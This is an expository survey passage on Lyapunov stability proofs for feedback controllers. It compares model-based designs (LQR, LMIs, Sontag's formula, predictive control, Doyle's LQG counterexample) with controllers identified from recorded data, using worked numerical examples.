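# Lyapunov Stability Guarantees for Controllers Learned from Data, Compared with Model-Based Control

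## Stability, Lyapunov functions and control from data

A feedback controller is a device or program that measures what a machine is doing and adjusts the machine's inputs in response. Thermostats, cruise control and aircraft autopilots are examples. An engineer first wants to know whether the machine will settle where it should and stay there. The standard way to prove this goes back to the 1892 doctoral thesis of the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. Engineers paid it little attention for decades, then took it up during the Cold War for aerospace guidance systems, which were too nonlinear for their other tools.

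Lyapunov's method proves stability from equations that describe the machine. Many controllers are now designed wholly or partly from recorded data instead, often because nobody has equations good enough to design with. The question is whether the same kind of stability proof is possible for these controllers, and what data and assumptions it would require.

### Feedback and the closed loop

Control engineers call the machine being controlled the *plant*. FBSwiki's *System Modeling* defines the plant's *state* as a set of variables that summarise its past for the purpose of predicting its future. A pendulum's state is its angle and angular velocity. The angle alone is not enough, because a pendulum passing through the bottom may be swinging left or right. If time runs in steps, the plant is described by a rule x⁺ = f(x, u), which gives the next state x⁺ from the current state x and input u.

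A controller is a second rule that turns the measured state into an input. When the plant and controller are connected, each affects the other, which is how FBSwiki's *Introduction* defines feedback. Together they form the *closed loop*; without the connection, the system is in open loop. An *equilibrium* is a state that the closed loop maps to itself, so a plant that starts exactly there stays there. By convention, the target is an equilibrium at x = 0, and x measures the deviation from it.

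The smallest example that shows the difficulty has one state and one input:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u

The state x could be the excess temperature of a tank in which a reaction speeds up as it warms. With no control (u = 0), any deviation grows by 20% a step, so a deviation of 1 becomes 6.2 after ten steps. With the controller u = −0.7x, the closed loop is x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x, and the deviation halves at every step. Feedback can also be worse than no control. With u = −3x, the closed loop is x⁺ = −1.8x, which overshoots the target by more at each step.

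### What stability means

*Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) defines two kinds of stability. An equilibrium is *stable* if for every tolerance ε > 0 there is a distance δ > 0 such that any trajectory starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it forever. It is *asymptotically stable* if it is stable and trajectories that start close enough converge to it.

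Convergence does not imply that a system starting near its equilibrium stays near it. For example, an aircraft that flew a complete loop after every gust, however slight, before returning to level flight would converge without being stable.

How close counts as "close enough" also matters in practice. The *region of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to the target. For x⁺ = 0.5x, it is the whole real line. For most nonlinear plants, it is only part of the state space, and a guarantee that doesn't specify this region may cover only deviations too small to matter.

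### Lyapunov's direct method

Checking the definitions of stability directly requires knowing every trajectory, and for most nonlinear plants nobody can write the trajectories down. *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024) gives the example of a pendulum with friction. There is no practical formula for its angle over time, but we know it ends up hanging still because friction drains its energy and nothing replaces it. Lyapunov's idea was that the same argument works with any energy-like quantity, even one that isn't a physical energy.

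Write the closed loop as x⁺ = f(x), with f continuous and f(0) = 0. Suppose that on some region D around the target there is a continuous function V with

- V(0) = 0 and V(x) > 0 everywhere else in D;
- V(f(x)) < V(x) for every x in D other than 0.

Then the target is asymptotically stable. V is a *Lyapunov function*, and together with a proof that it meets these conditions on a stated region it makes up a *stability certificate*. If the second condition holds only with ≤, the theorem still gives stability but not convergence. (That happens with the pendulum's energy, which stops falling for an instant at the top of each swing. An extension called LaSalle's invariance principle deals with such cases.)

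V = x² is a Lyapunov function for the example plant under u = −0.7x, because each step changes it to (0.5x)² = 0.25x², a quarter of its previous value. This proves stability using only the one-step dynamics, without computing a trajectory.

Why does one step suffice? Take staying close first. A trajectory that begins where V is small can never reach a place where V is larger than it was at the start, and near the target, small V means small x. One detail is peculiar to discrete time, where the state jumps and might in principle hop over a rim of high V to low ground beyond. Continuity of f rules this out for starts near enough to the target, since f maps points near 0 to points near 0. (Bof and colleagues, who adapt a continuous-time proof, skip this step.)

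Convergence needs a further argument, because a quantity can keep decreasing and still level off above zero, as 1 + 1/k does. Suppose V levelled off at some c > 0 along a trajectory. The trajectory would then stay in a closed, bounded set of states that excludes the target. On that set the one-step drop V(x) − V(f(x)) is continuous and positive, so it has a smallest value γ > 0, and V falls by at least γ at every step. If V began at 1 and γ were 0.01, V would be negative after 101 steps, which is impossible because V is never negative. So V goes to zero, and x converges to the target. Bof and colleagues use the same argument.

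V can fall even while the state moves away from the target. Take a closed loop with two states, x₁⁺ = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂ and x₂⁺ = 0.5x₂. Starting from (0, 1), the state moves to (2, 0.5), about twice as far from the target, so the squared distance x₁² + x₂² is not a Lyapunov function. But V = x₁² + 16x₂² goes from 16 to 8, then to 5, then to 2.5, and it falls from every other nonzero starting state. An asymptotically stable linear closed loop x⁺ = Mx always has a quadratic Lyapunov function V = xᵀPx, where P is a positive definite matrix. One finds P by choosing any positive definite Q and solving MᵀPM − P = −Q. Bof and colleagues prove that a positive definite solution exists exactly when the loop is asymptotically stable. No method this general exists for nonlinear plants, so finding V is the hard part, and a plant may be stable even if a search for V fails.

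### How far the guarantee reaches

A Lyapunov function also gives an estimate of the region of attraction. Suppose the *sublevel set* G, the set of all states with V(x) ≤ c, is bounded, and V decreases from every point of G except the target. If x is any other point of G, the next state has V(f(x)) < V(x) ≤ c, so it is also in G. The state therefore stays in G as V keeps decreasing, and by the argument of the last few paragraphs, it converges to the target. So G lies inside the region of attraction.

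The certified region has to be a sublevel set of V, because even if V decreases at the starting state, the next state might be one where V increases.

Tedrake illustrates this in continuous time with a cubic term, and a similar example works in discrete time. Suppose the tank's true behaviour is x⁺ = 1.2x + x³ + u, but the engineer's model omits the cubic term. Under u = −0.7x the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.5x + x³ = (0.5 + x²)x. V = x² falls as long as 0.5 + x² < 1, or |x| is below about 0.707. Every sublevel set inside that interval is a valid estimate of the region of attraction. From 0.6 the state goes to 0.52, 0.40 and 0.26, but from 0.8 it goes to 0.91, 1.21, 2.40 and 15.0. The controller and the Lyapunov function are the same as before, but the guarantee now holds only on an interval instead of the whole line, and an engineer who relied on the linear model would not know this.

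For stability to be guaranteed from every starting state, V must decrease along trajectories everywhere and grow without bound as x does. The growth condition keeps every sublevel set bounded, so a trajectory cannot go to infinity while V decreases.

### Disturbances and model error

Real plants do not sit exactly at an equilibrium, because something is always pushing them. Let w be the disturbance at each step, so that the closed loop of the example is x⁺ = 0.5x + w. If w never dies out the state cannot converge to zero, and asymptotic stability is the wrong thing to ask for. The usual replacement is *input-to-state stability*, which Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write as

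‖xₖ‖ ≤ β(‖x₀‖, k) + γ(largest ‖wⱼ‖ so far)

Here β grows with the starting distance and decays to zero as the step count k rises, while γ is zero at zero and increases with the size of the disturbance. The effect of the starting state therefore fades, leaving a bound that depends only on the largest disturbance. In the example the bound is 0.5ᵏ|x₀| + 2·(largest |w|). If the disturbance never exceeds 0.1, the state stays within 0.2 of the target, plus a margin that shrinks to zero as k rises.

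A Lyapunov function can also prove this property under a weaker condition, which allows V to rise by no more than a bound that depends on w. With V = x², the one-step change is (0.5x + w)² − x², which is at most −0.5x² + 2w². So V falls whenever |x| > 2|w|, which gives the same factor of 2.

For controllers learned from data, w can also represent model error. Schoellig and colleagues include this error in w along with the outside disturbances, which lets them treat the real plant as the model plus a disturbance. The guarantee still holds if someone can bound that combined disturbance, and much of the disagreement over learned controllers is about who can bound it and how.

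### What a recording contains

Every check so far used f. The condition V(f(x)) < V(x) must hold at infinitely many states, but a recording contains only finitely many. For a linear plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu, however, a few samples can determine how the plant behaves everywhere.

The standard notation puts the recording into three matrices. U holds the inputs, one column per time step; X holds the states at which those inputs acted; and X⁺ holds the states one step later. Suppose an engineer starts the example plant at x = 1, applies u = 0 and then u = −1. The state goes from 1 to 1.2 and then to 1.44 − 1 = 0.44. So

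U = [0  −1],  X = [1  1.2],  X⁺ = [1.2  0.44].

If the plant is x⁺ = ax + bu with a and b unknown, these two noise-free samples are enough to find both. The first column gives a = 1.2, and the second gives 0.44 = 1.2a − b, so b = 1.

They are enough because the rows of U and X are not multiples of each other. In general, for a plant with n states and m inputs, the *rank condition* is that the matrix formed by stacking U on top of X has rank n + m, which means that no row is a linear combination of the others. *Data informativity* (van Waarde, Eising and colleagues, 2019) shows that without noise, the condition holds exactly when only one linear plant fits the data.

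If the engineer makes the recording while u = −0.7x is already running, it does not identify the plant. The states are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the inputs are −0.7 and −0.35. The input row is −0.7 times the state row, so every plant with a − 0.7b = 0.5 fits. These include the true pair (1.2, 1), as well as (0.5, 0), whose input does nothing, and (−0.2, −1), whose input acts in the opposite direction. The plants that could have produced the recording are the *data-consistent systems*. Nobody can tell from the recording which one is real, so van Waarde and colleagues count a controller as proven only if it works for all of them.

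The controller u = −0.7x stabilises every plant consistent with the data, because it turns each of them into x⁺ = 0.5x. The data are therefore enough to prove that this gain is stabilising, even though they cannot identify the plant. They cannot prove this for any other linear gain, because each one destabilises at least one plant consistent with the data. Van Waarde and colleagues show more generally that finding a stabilising controller can take less information than identifying the plant. Finding the controller that minimises a quadratic cost takes essentially the same information as identifying the plant.

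An engineer planning an experiment can choose the inputs but not the states, which depend on the unknown plant, so a condition on the inputs alone would be useful. An input sequence is *persistently exciting* of order L if the matrix whose columns are its successive windows of L inputs has full row rank. *Willems' Fundamental Lemma for State-space Systems and its Extension to Multiple Datasets* (2020) includes an elementary proof that sufficiently exciting inputs guarantee the rank condition on inputs and states together if the plant is controllable, meaning that its inputs can steer the state anywhere. For the rank condition stated above, the order needed is n + 1.

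De Persis and Tesi (2019) note in *Formulas for Data-driven Control* that excitation of that order requires at least (m + 1)n + m samples. That is 3 for the example plant and 14 for a plant with four states and two inputs. The two-sample recording above is too short to qualify but still satisfies the rank condition, so persistent excitation is sufficient but not necessary. A third input of u = 0 would make the sequence persistently exciting of order 2.

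The rank condition is a yes-or-no test, which is inadequate when the data are noisy. Suppose the second input had been −0.01 instead of −1. The state would have gone to 1.43, and the rank would still be 2. But if the sensor read 1.44, the engineer would compute b = 0 and conclude that the input has no effect. With u = −1, the same sensor error of 0.01 changes b by only 0.01. *Robust Fundamental Lemma for Data-driven Control* (2022) replaces the yes-or-no test with the smallest singular value of the stacked input and state matrix, which measures roughly how far the data are from failing the rank condition. In its comparison, data from more strongly exciting inputs were better suited to control.

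### Model-based, indirect and direct control

*Model-based* control starts from a model of the plant. In the classical case, the engineer already has this model from physics or earlier tests. When the model has to come from data, there are two approaches.

*Indirect* data-driven control identifies a model from the recording and then designs the controller from the model. With the two samples above, an engineer would compute a = 1.2 and b = 1 and then choose a gain. *Direct* data-driven control computes the controller from the recording without identifying a model. For the same plant, adding 0.16 times the first sample to 0.7 times the second gives a combined state of 0.16 + 0.84 = 1, a combined input of −0.7 and a combined next state of 0.192 + 0.308 = 0.5. Because the plant is linear, it would move from x = 1 to x = 0.5 under u = −0.7x. This gives the closed loop x⁺ = 0.5x without computing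 a or b. De Persis and Tesi treat weights like 0.16 and 0.7 as the unknowns of the design and search for ones that give a stable loop.

The word "direct" can also describe proofs, as in *Direct vs. Indirect Data-Driven Control* (Vuille, Berger and Jungers, 2026), which applies it to methods that build a Lyapunov function straight from data. According to *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026), it is hard to say how far the identified model is from the true plant when using an indirect method, while with a direct method it is hard to show that a conclusion from finite data still holds for behaviour outside the data.

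The direct and indirect routes are less distinct than their names suggest. Noise-free data that satisfy the rank condition determine the model, even if a direct method never computes it. For noisy data, *Bridging direct & indirect data-driven control formulations via regularizations and relaxations* (2021) found that a direct method with a suitable penalty term (a regulariser) is a convex relaxation of the indirect one, in which the penalty replaces the identification step.

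The six views below differ on how to get a stability proof, or whether to seek one: design the controller from a known model, identify a model from data first, adapt the controller while it runs, compute the controller directly from data, learn a Lyapunov function along with the controller, or use reinforcement learning, which improves a controller by trial and error and often provides no proof. They also disagree about whether a model is needed, what must be assumed beyond the data, and whether the proof still holds on the physical machine.

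## The case for designing from a known model

An engineer who has equations for the plant can finish the stability proof before switching on the controller. The proof covers every state in a specified region, including states the plant has never visited. For linear plants, if any linear state feedback stabilises the model, standard software will find one, along with a Lyapunov function for it.

### The linear quadratic regulator

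The best-known design of this kind is the *linear quadratic regulator* (LQR). For a plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu, the engineer picks positive definite weights Q and R and minimises the sum of xᵀQx + uᵀRu over all future steps. The first term charges for distance from the target, the second for control effort. The best controller turns out to be linear, u = Kx, with

S = Q + AᵀSA − AᵀSB(R + BᵀSB)⁻¹BᵀSA

K = −(R + BᵀSB)⁻¹BᵀSA.

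The first line is the *Riccati equation*. If some controller stabilises the plant, the equation has a positive definite solution S, and xᵀSx is the lowest total cost achievable from x.

V = xᵀSx is also a Lyapunov function. The total cost from x equals the cost of the current step plus the total cost from the next state, so

V(x⁺) − V(x) = −(xᵀQx + uᵀRu),

which is negative everywhere except at the target. Solving for the best controller therefore produces the stability certificate as a by-product. For the example plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u with Q = R = 1, the Riccati equation reduces to S² − 1.44S − 1 = 0. This gives S ≈ 1.95, K ≈ −0.79 and a closed loop x⁺ ≈ 0.41x. From x = 1, V drops from 1.95 to 0.32, and the difference of 1.63 is exactly what that step cost.

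### Finding a gain by convex optimisation

Sometimes the engineer has no particular cost in mind and just wants a gain K that provably works. The natural approach is to search for K and a Lyapunov function together. A gain K is stabilising exactly when some P ≻ 0 (meaning P is positive definite) satisfies

(A + BK)P(A + BK)ᵀ − P ≺ 0.

The unknowns K and P multiply each other, so the set of solutions is not convex and a solver can get stuck, but two steps fix this.

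The first step is to replace K with a new unknown Y = KP. Then (A + BK)P = AP + BY, and since P is invertible, we can compute K = YP⁻¹ at the end. With N = AP + BY, the condition becomes P − NP⁻¹Nᵀ ≻ 0, which still contains an inverse.

The second step removes it with the *Schur complement*. Consider the block matrix with rows [P, N] and [Nᵀ, P]. Its quadratic form is vᵀPv + 2vᵀNw + wᵀPw. For fixed v this is smallest at w = −P⁻¹Nᵀv, where it equals vᵀ(P − NP⁻¹Nᵀ)v. So the block matrix is positive definite exactly when P ≻ 0 and P − NP⁻¹Nᵀ ≻ 0. With a semicolon separating the rows, the condition is now

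[P, AP + BY; (AP + BY)ᵀ, P] ≻ 0.

Because P and Y enter only linearly, this is a *linear matrix inequality* (LMI), a convex condition that standard solvers handle well. Minimising over v instead of w shows that the Lyapunov function is V = xᵀP⁻¹x.

Nothing is lost along the way. For the example plant with P = 1, the LMI says |1.2 + Y| < 1, so K can be anything between −2.2 and −0.2, and those are all the stabilising gains there are. (Direct data-driven methods keep this inequality and put recorded data where A and B stand.)

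The LMI can also be used when the model is only roughly known, provided someone supplies bounds on the uncertainty. Suppose the tank's input gain lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The engineer imposes the LMI at both ends with the same P and Y, and because B enters linearly, it holds for every value in between. Any K strictly between −1.83 and −0.25 satisfies the LMI at both ends.

### Control Lyapunov functions

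No Riccati equation serves the same purpose for nonlinear plants in general, but designers can start from a *control Lyapunov function* V. At every state other than the target, some input would decrease V, so designers can find V before they have a controller.

The theory is usually written in continuous time, for plants ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where ẋ is the rate of change of the state x and u is the input. V then changes at the rate a + bu, where a = ∇V·f and b = ∇V·g. Wherever b is nonzero, a large enough input of the right sign makes this rate negative. The condition therefore restricts V only where b = 0, and there a must be negative.

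This does not yet give a usable controller, because inputs chosen separately at each state might jump about wildly. Zvi Artstein proved in 1983 that they need not: if a smooth control Lyapunov function exists that grows without bound, then so does a stabilising feedback law that is smooth everywhere except possibly at the target. Artstein's proof was not constructive. Sontag (1989), in *A 'universal' construction of Artstein's theorem on nonlinear stabilization*, gave an explicit formula. For one input it is

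u = −(a + √(a² + b⁴)) / b where b ≠ 0, and u = 0 where b = 0.

Substituting this into a + bu gives −√(a² + b⁴), which is negative at every state except the target. Sontag derived the formula from LQR: he held x fixed, treated a and b as the coefficients of a one-state linear plant, and solved that plant's Riccati equation. If small inputs are enough to decrease V near the target, the controller is also continuous there.

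The system ẋ = x + x³ + u is a continuous-time system similar to the tank. With V = x²/2, a = x² + x⁴ and b = x, so Sontag's formula gives the closed loop ẋ = −x√((1 + x²)² + 1), which converges to zero from every starting state. The linear controller u = −2x would give ẋ = −x + x³, which diverges from any starting state with |x| > 1.

Some plants have no smooth control Lyapunov function. Hirschorn's *Lower Bounded Control-Lyapunov Functions* starts from Brockett's condition, a well-known topological obstruction that rules out smooth stabilising feedback for certain plants. The standard example is a cart that can roll and turn but not slide sideways. It can reach any parking position, but no smooth feedback law based only on its current state stabilises it there, so designers must use discontinuous or time-varying laws.

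For polynomial dynamics, *sum-of-squares* programming automates much of the search for a Lyapunov function. A polynomial that is a sum of squares can't be negative, and checking for such a decomposition is again a problem with linear matrix inequalities. For ẋ = −x + x³ and V = x², the rate of decrease is 2x² − 2x⁴, which can be rewritten as

2x²·(c − x²) + 2(1 − c)x².

For any c < 1, both terms are nonnegative when x² ≤ c, and the second is positive away from the target. This certifies every such sublevel set, and their union is the true region of attraction. A solver finds multipliers like 2x² automatically.

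The matrix in a sum-of-squares search grows quickly with the number of states. For polynomials of degree 6, it has 286 rows with 10 states and 1,771 with 20. The search can also miss valid Lyapunov functions, because some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. Researchers have tried neural networks as Lyapunov functions partly because of these limits.

### Predictive control

LQR also does not account for actuator limits. If the input to the example plant is limited to |u| ≤ 1, no controller can bring the plant back from x = 6, because the deviation grows by 1.2 in a step and the input can remove at most 1.

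*Model predictive control* (MPC) handles such limits by planning. At every step it uses the model to find the lowest-cost sequence of N inputs that stays within them, applies the first input, and plans again from the new state. Planning ahead does not by itself guarantee stability. With N = 1 and a cost of x² + u² for the current step, the lowest-cost input is always u = 0, which leaves the unstable plant uncontrolled.

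The standard fix adds a terminal cost F(x) and a terminal set T in which the plan must finish. Inside T, a known backup controller must respect the limits, keep the state in T, and lower F at each step by at least that step's cost ℓ. LQR provides all of this. For the example plant, F can be 1.95x², the backup controller can use the gain −0.79, and T can be the set |x| ≤ 1.26, where the LQR input stays within the limit.

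Now let J(x) be the cost of the best plan from x, and let z be the state where that plan ends. After one step, one possible new plan is to carry on with the old one and add a single backup input at the end. It respects every limit and finishes in T, so the controller never runs out of admissible plans. Its cost is J(x), minus the cost ℓ(x, u) of the step just taken, plus the backup step's cost, plus the change in F from z to the state after it. By the choice of F, the last two together are at most zero. The best new plan costs no more than this one, so

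J(x⁺) ≤ J(x) − ℓ(x, u).

The optimal cost J is therefore a Lyapunov function, although nobody ever writes it down as a formula.

The guarantee covers every state from which some admissible plan reaches the terminal set T in N steps. For the example plant, this region is |x| ≤ 3.50 with N = 5 and |x| ≤ 4.40 with N = 10, and its boundary approaches the hard limit of 5 as N grows. Schoellig and colleagues make the same point about predictive safety filters, which use such plans to check another controller's inputs. T can be small and simple because planning extends the guarantee beyond it.

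### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mistakes in the mathematics are becoming less of a worry. In *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover*, Affeldt, Ishiguro and colleagues (2026) proved Lyapunov's stability theorem in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a proof. They then applied their library to an algorithm that estimates how far a humanoid robot is leaning. They proved that, from any physically meaningful start, the estimation error converges to one of two equilibria, one where the error is zero and one where the estimate is exactly upside down. They have not yet formalised the further claim, made in the original human-written analysis, that almost every start leads to zero error.

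*Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (Doll and Shames, 2026) does similar work in another proof assistant, Lean. Its stability theorem covers discrete-time systems, continuous-time systems, and hybrid systems, which mix smooth motion with jumps. Lean can also check certificates produced by a numerical solver, after which their validity no longer depends on the solver's rounding.

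But Doll and Shames warn that Lean checks theorems, not definitions, so a slightly wrong definition can make a wrong statement provable. In a stability proof, the plant model is a definition. If an engineer leaves the cubic term out of the tank's equations, Lean will correctly verify a theorem about those equations, but they won't describe the actual tank.

### When the plant differs from the model

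A model-based design can fail when the real system differs too much from the model. Sontag's controller above stabilises ẋ = x + x³ + u from every initial state. If the true cubic term is 3x³, the same controller fails from every initial state with |x| above about 1.10.

Engineers traditionally express this tolerance as two margins. The *gain margin* is the range of factors m by which the plant's response to its input can differ from the model without destabilising the loop. The *phase margin* is the extra phase lag, such as the lag from a slow actuator, that the loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable.

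Here continuous-time LQR has a remarkable property. Set R = I for simplicity, so that the controller is u = −BᵀSx, and suppose the real plant responds m times as strongly as the model. The continuous-time Riccati equation, AᵀS + SA − SBBᵀS + Q = 0, then gives

dV/dt = −xᵀQx − (2m − 1)‖u‖².

This is negative for every m ≥ 1/2. The same Lyapunov function that proves stability for the model therefore proves it for a plant with half or a thousand times the expected input gain. The proof also holds if m varies over time.

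According to Safonov and Fan's *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin* (1997), the MIT student P. K. Wong proved the gain result in 1975 for simultaneous changes in all inputs. Safonov and Athans's *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators* (1977) extended it to phase changes of up to 60° in every input channel. *Guaranteed Stability Margins for Decentralized Linear Quadratic Regulators* (2023) traces both margins to an inequality due to Kalman. With one input, the inequality keeps the loop's frequency response L at least a distance 1 from the critical point −1. A phase lag destabilises the loop by rotating a point where |L| = 1 onto −1. Any such point lies on the unit circle at least 1 away from −1, so the rotation must be at least 60°.

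These margins still matter in aircraft design. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares LQR with backstepping, another Lyapunov-based method, for suppressing an unwanted rolling motion. The two had equally large margins on the plant tested, but Kalman's inequality guarantees the LQR margins at every flight point a production design has to cover.

The guarantee is weaker in discrete time. On the example plant, the LQR gain can still be multiplied by any factor from about 0.25 to 2.77 without losing stability. The margin is much smaller for x⁺ = 10x + u, a plant whose deviation grows tenfold between samples without control. Stability requires an effective gain between −11 and −9, so no linear gain can tolerate more than about 10% error in both directions. Sampling faster restores the continuous-time margins.

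### Doyle's counterexample

All of this assumes the controller measures the full state. Usually it has only a few sensors and has to estimate the rest. The optimal estimator for a linear plant with Gaussian noise is the *Kalman filter*, which runs a copy of the model alongside the plant and corrects it with each measurement. Feeding its estimate to the LQR gain gives the *linear quadratic Gaussian* (LQG) controller, which is optimal for the model and provably stabilises it.

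The margins do not survive. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, wrote what may be the shortest abstract in control theory: "There are none." The counterexample has two states and one sensor:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w,  ẋ₂ = x₂ + mu + w,  y = x₁ + v.

Here w and v are noise, and m is the input gain, which the design takes to be 1. The cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², and the noises w and v have intensities σ and 1. Let f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ), which are the sizes of the control and filter gains. With both states measured, the LQR loop is stable for every m above 2/f, which is always less than 1/2. With the Kalman filter included, stability requires

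m < 1 + 1/(df).

Since d and f both exceed 4, a plant gain 6.25% above the model's destabilises the loop whatever weights the engineer picks. For q = σ = 1, the loop is stable only for m between about 0.92 and 1.06. If d and f are both 10,000, a gain error of one part in a hundred million is enough to destabilise it.

The difference comes from the filter, whose internal model of the plant still uses m = 1. When the real gain is different, the filter's estimates are wrong, and the controller acts on them. Doyle also noted that the margins shrink as the control weight gets smaller or the assumed process noise gets larger, though engineers had often regarded both changes as ways to make a design less sensitive.

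The LQG stability proof is correct, but it applies only when the plant gain m is 1. An LQG controller might work very well at that gain and be unstable at 0.9 or 1.1 (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2010), and Doyle's example with q = σ = 1 behaves this way.

Practitioners had already run into the problem. Safonov and Fan recall a classified study in which an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas. A design for the F-8C Crusader aircraft also disappointed. They write that theorists since 1959 had been building methods guaranteed to give stable and even optimal controllers, "provided that one began with a sufficiently accurate plant model."

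Engineers using model-based control can design for the error. *An approach to the LQG/LTR design problem with specifications* (2025) describes how Doyle's counterexample led to a decade of work on restoring the lost margins. One method is to design the filter as if a lot of extra noise entered through the plant's input. In Doyle's example, assuming that all the noise enters this way, with intensity 10⁶ and q = 1, widens the stable range to between about 0.52 and 6.05, but the filter is no longer optimal for the real noise.

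Engineers still make this trade. Each detector of LIGO, the gravitational-wave observatory, has more than 300 controllers, mostly designed by hand. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, MacMillan and McCuller (2026) report that optimal solutions for these detectors tend to be at the edge of stability. To get acceptable margins for a mirror-alignment loop, they combined LQG with H∞ control, which limits the loop's worst-case response.

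Doyle's result does not justify skipping the model. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) studies a discrete-time variant in which the input gain is unknown and must be learned from experiments. It proves a lower bound on the extra cost of any method that turns a dataset into a stabilising linear controller, whether or not the method identifies a model along the way. In the paper's example, a single number σ sets both the control weight and the sensor noise, and the bound grows like σ^(−3/2) as σ shrinks. Once there are enough data for the bound to apply, making σ a hundred times smaller requires roughly a thousand times as many experiments to keep the bound at the same level.

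## The case for identifying a model first

Doyle's example shows that a small model error can destabilise a controller that is provably stable for the model. Engineers who identify a model from data can estimate, under assumptions about the noise, how far it might be from the true plant, and then pick a controller that tolerates errors of that size. They can still use LQR, linear matrix inequalities and predictive control.

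### Least-squares identification

To fit a linear model, the engineer takes the recording matrices U, X and X⁺ and picks the A and B that minimise the sum of the squared entries of X⁺ − AX − BU. If M is X stacked on top of U, the solution is

[Â  B̂] = X⁺Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹,

and the inverse exists exactly when the data satisfy the rank condition. Now suppose the true plant is x⁺ = Ax + Bu + w, and let W hold the noise w at each step. Substituting X⁺ = [A  B]M + W gives the error:

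[Â  B̂] − [A  B] = WMᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹.

The error shrinks as the states and inputs in M get larger relative to the noise. W is unknown, so any bound on the error needs an assumption about W.

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, assume Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. In their experiment, the engineer starts the plant at zero, drives it for T steps with random Gaussian inputs of standard deviation ρ, records one more transition, and repeats all this N times. Let n be the number of states, m the number of inputs, and q = √((n + 2m)·log(36/δ)/N). If N is at least 8(n + m) + 16 log(4/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ

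‖Â − A‖ ≤ 16σq/√λ  and  ‖B̂ − B‖ ≤ 16σq/ρ,

where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance of the state after T steps. Both errors shrink like 1/√N, so halving them takes four times as many runs. The constants vary a lot between plants, and Schoellig and colleagues note that in the worst cases the number of samples needed grows exponentially.

Instability makes A easier to estimate, because an unstable plant amplifies its inputs, which makes λ larger. With ρ = 1, the example plant's state has a variance of about 18 after six steps. If a were 0.5 instead of 1.2, the variance would be 1.3, and the bound on the error in a would be almost four times as large.

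The proof needs the restarts. In one long run, the noise at each step affects all later states, so W and M are correlated and the standard argument fails. Later work extended such bounds to single runs of stable linear plants.

### From an error bound to a stability guarantee

Suppose the fit gives x⁺ = 1.2x + u, but the true coefficients are 1.2 + Δa and 1 + Δb. Under u = −0.7x the true closed loop is

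x⁺ = (0.5 + Δa − 0.7Δb)x.

If |Δa| + 0.7|Δb| < 0.5, the factor in brackets lies between 0 and 1, so V = x² falls at every step. The engineer only needs to know that the errors satisfy this inequality, not their exact values.

The same idea works with more states if we treat the model error as a disturbance. The true closed loop is x⁺ = (Â + B̂K)x + e, where e = (ΔA + ΔB·K)x. Let g be the most that the model's closed loop can amplify a disturbance (formally, the H∞ norm of (zI − Â − B̂K)⁻¹). By the small-gain theorem, the true loop is stable if ‖ΔA + ΔB·K‖·g < 1, because the disturbance that the state creates is then too weak to sustain the state. In the example, g = 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, which gives the same limit of 0.5. A stable loop can still fail this test. For example, an error of Δa = −1 fails it, although the true loop x⁺ = −0.5x converges.

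With T = 6, ρ = 1, σ = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the error bounds in the example after N runs are about 1.7/√N for a and 7.1/√N for b. Getting |Δa| + 0.7|Δb| below 0.5 using these bounds takes 177 runs. This is far more than necessary, since the typical error in b after 177 runs is less than 0.01, while the bound is 0.53.

The engineer also can't evaluate the bound on A in advance, because λ depends on the unknown plant. Dean and colleagues give a second bound that uses the recorded states and inputs instead. In this example it is about fifteen times tighter, so ten runs would typically bound the errors by 0.04 and 0.17, which is more than enough.

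Their experiments use a third method, the *bootstrap*. They simulate the fitted model thousands of times with fresh noise, refit it each time, and take the 95th percentile of the resulting errors. The estimates were about twice the true errors. But the bootstrap has no finite-sample proof in this setting, so a stability guarantee that relies on it depends on that empirical evidence.

### Designing for every plant in the error set

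*Robust synthesis* is the search for a controller that stabilises every plant within the error bounds. Suppose that each coefficient of the model x⁺ = 1.2x + u could be off by up to e. The controller u = −kx must then keep 1.2 + e − k(1 − e) below 1 and 1.2 − e − k(1 + e) above −1. Such a k exists for any e below about 0.45, and near that limit k must be close to 1.2. The LQR gain for Q = R = 1, k = 0.79, stabilises all these plants only for e up to 0.33. As R increases relative to Q, LQR uses less control effort, k falls towards 0.37, and the limit on e drops towards 0.12.

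With many states, searching for K directly is a nonconvex problem. Dean and colleagues search instead over the closed loop's responses to a disturbance. Let Φx(k) and Φu(k) be the state and input k steps after a unit disturbance. They satisfy

Φx(k + 1) = ÂΦx(k) + B̂Φu(k),  Φx(1) = I,

which is linear in the unknowns. The small-gain test becomes a limit on the size of these responses, weighted by the error bounds, and this is a convex constraint. The controller can be recovered from Φx and Φu afterwards.

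They also bound how much performance the robust controller loses by allowing for model error. Let εA and εB be the error bounds, K* the optimal gain for the true plant, and g* the amplification of its closed loop. Define ζ = (εA + εB‖K*‖)·g*. If ζ ≤ 1/5, the robust controller's cost, measured as the square root of the usual LQR average, exceeds the optimum by at most a fraction 5ζ. For the example plant with Q = R = 1, the condition is εa + 0.79εb ≤ 0.12. The guaranteed gap is proportional to the error, so it shrinks like 1/√N.

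A simpler version searches only for a fixed gain K by solving a semidefinite program. The program produces a matrix P for which V = xᵀP⁻¹x decreases along the trajectories of every plant in the error set. In the experiments, this version had a slightly higher running cost than the full one.

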